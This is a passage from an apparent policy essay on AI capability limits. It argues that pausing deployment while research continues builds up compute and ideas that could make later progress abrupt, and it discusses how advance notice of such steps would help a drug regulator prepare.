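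A pause on algorithms also matters because unused ideas would otherwise build up. Suppose companies held their released models at the genius level for three years but kept doing research. If their computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, they would end with about 16 times as much of it, plus three years of unused ideas. Ability could then jump within months. Such a limit would lengthen the stay at the genius level but make later improvement faster, so governments would have to use the extra time to prepare.

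If a limit held, the drug regulator's position would be similar to the case of limited effect, except that politics rather than biology would determine when the limit ended. The steps that Altman and Brockman propose would help if companies had to announce when they were seeking to pass one. A director who needed three years to expand the agency could then ask for three years' notice of any step likely to bring a wave of new drugs, whereas nobody can arrange such notice for a technical breakthrough.
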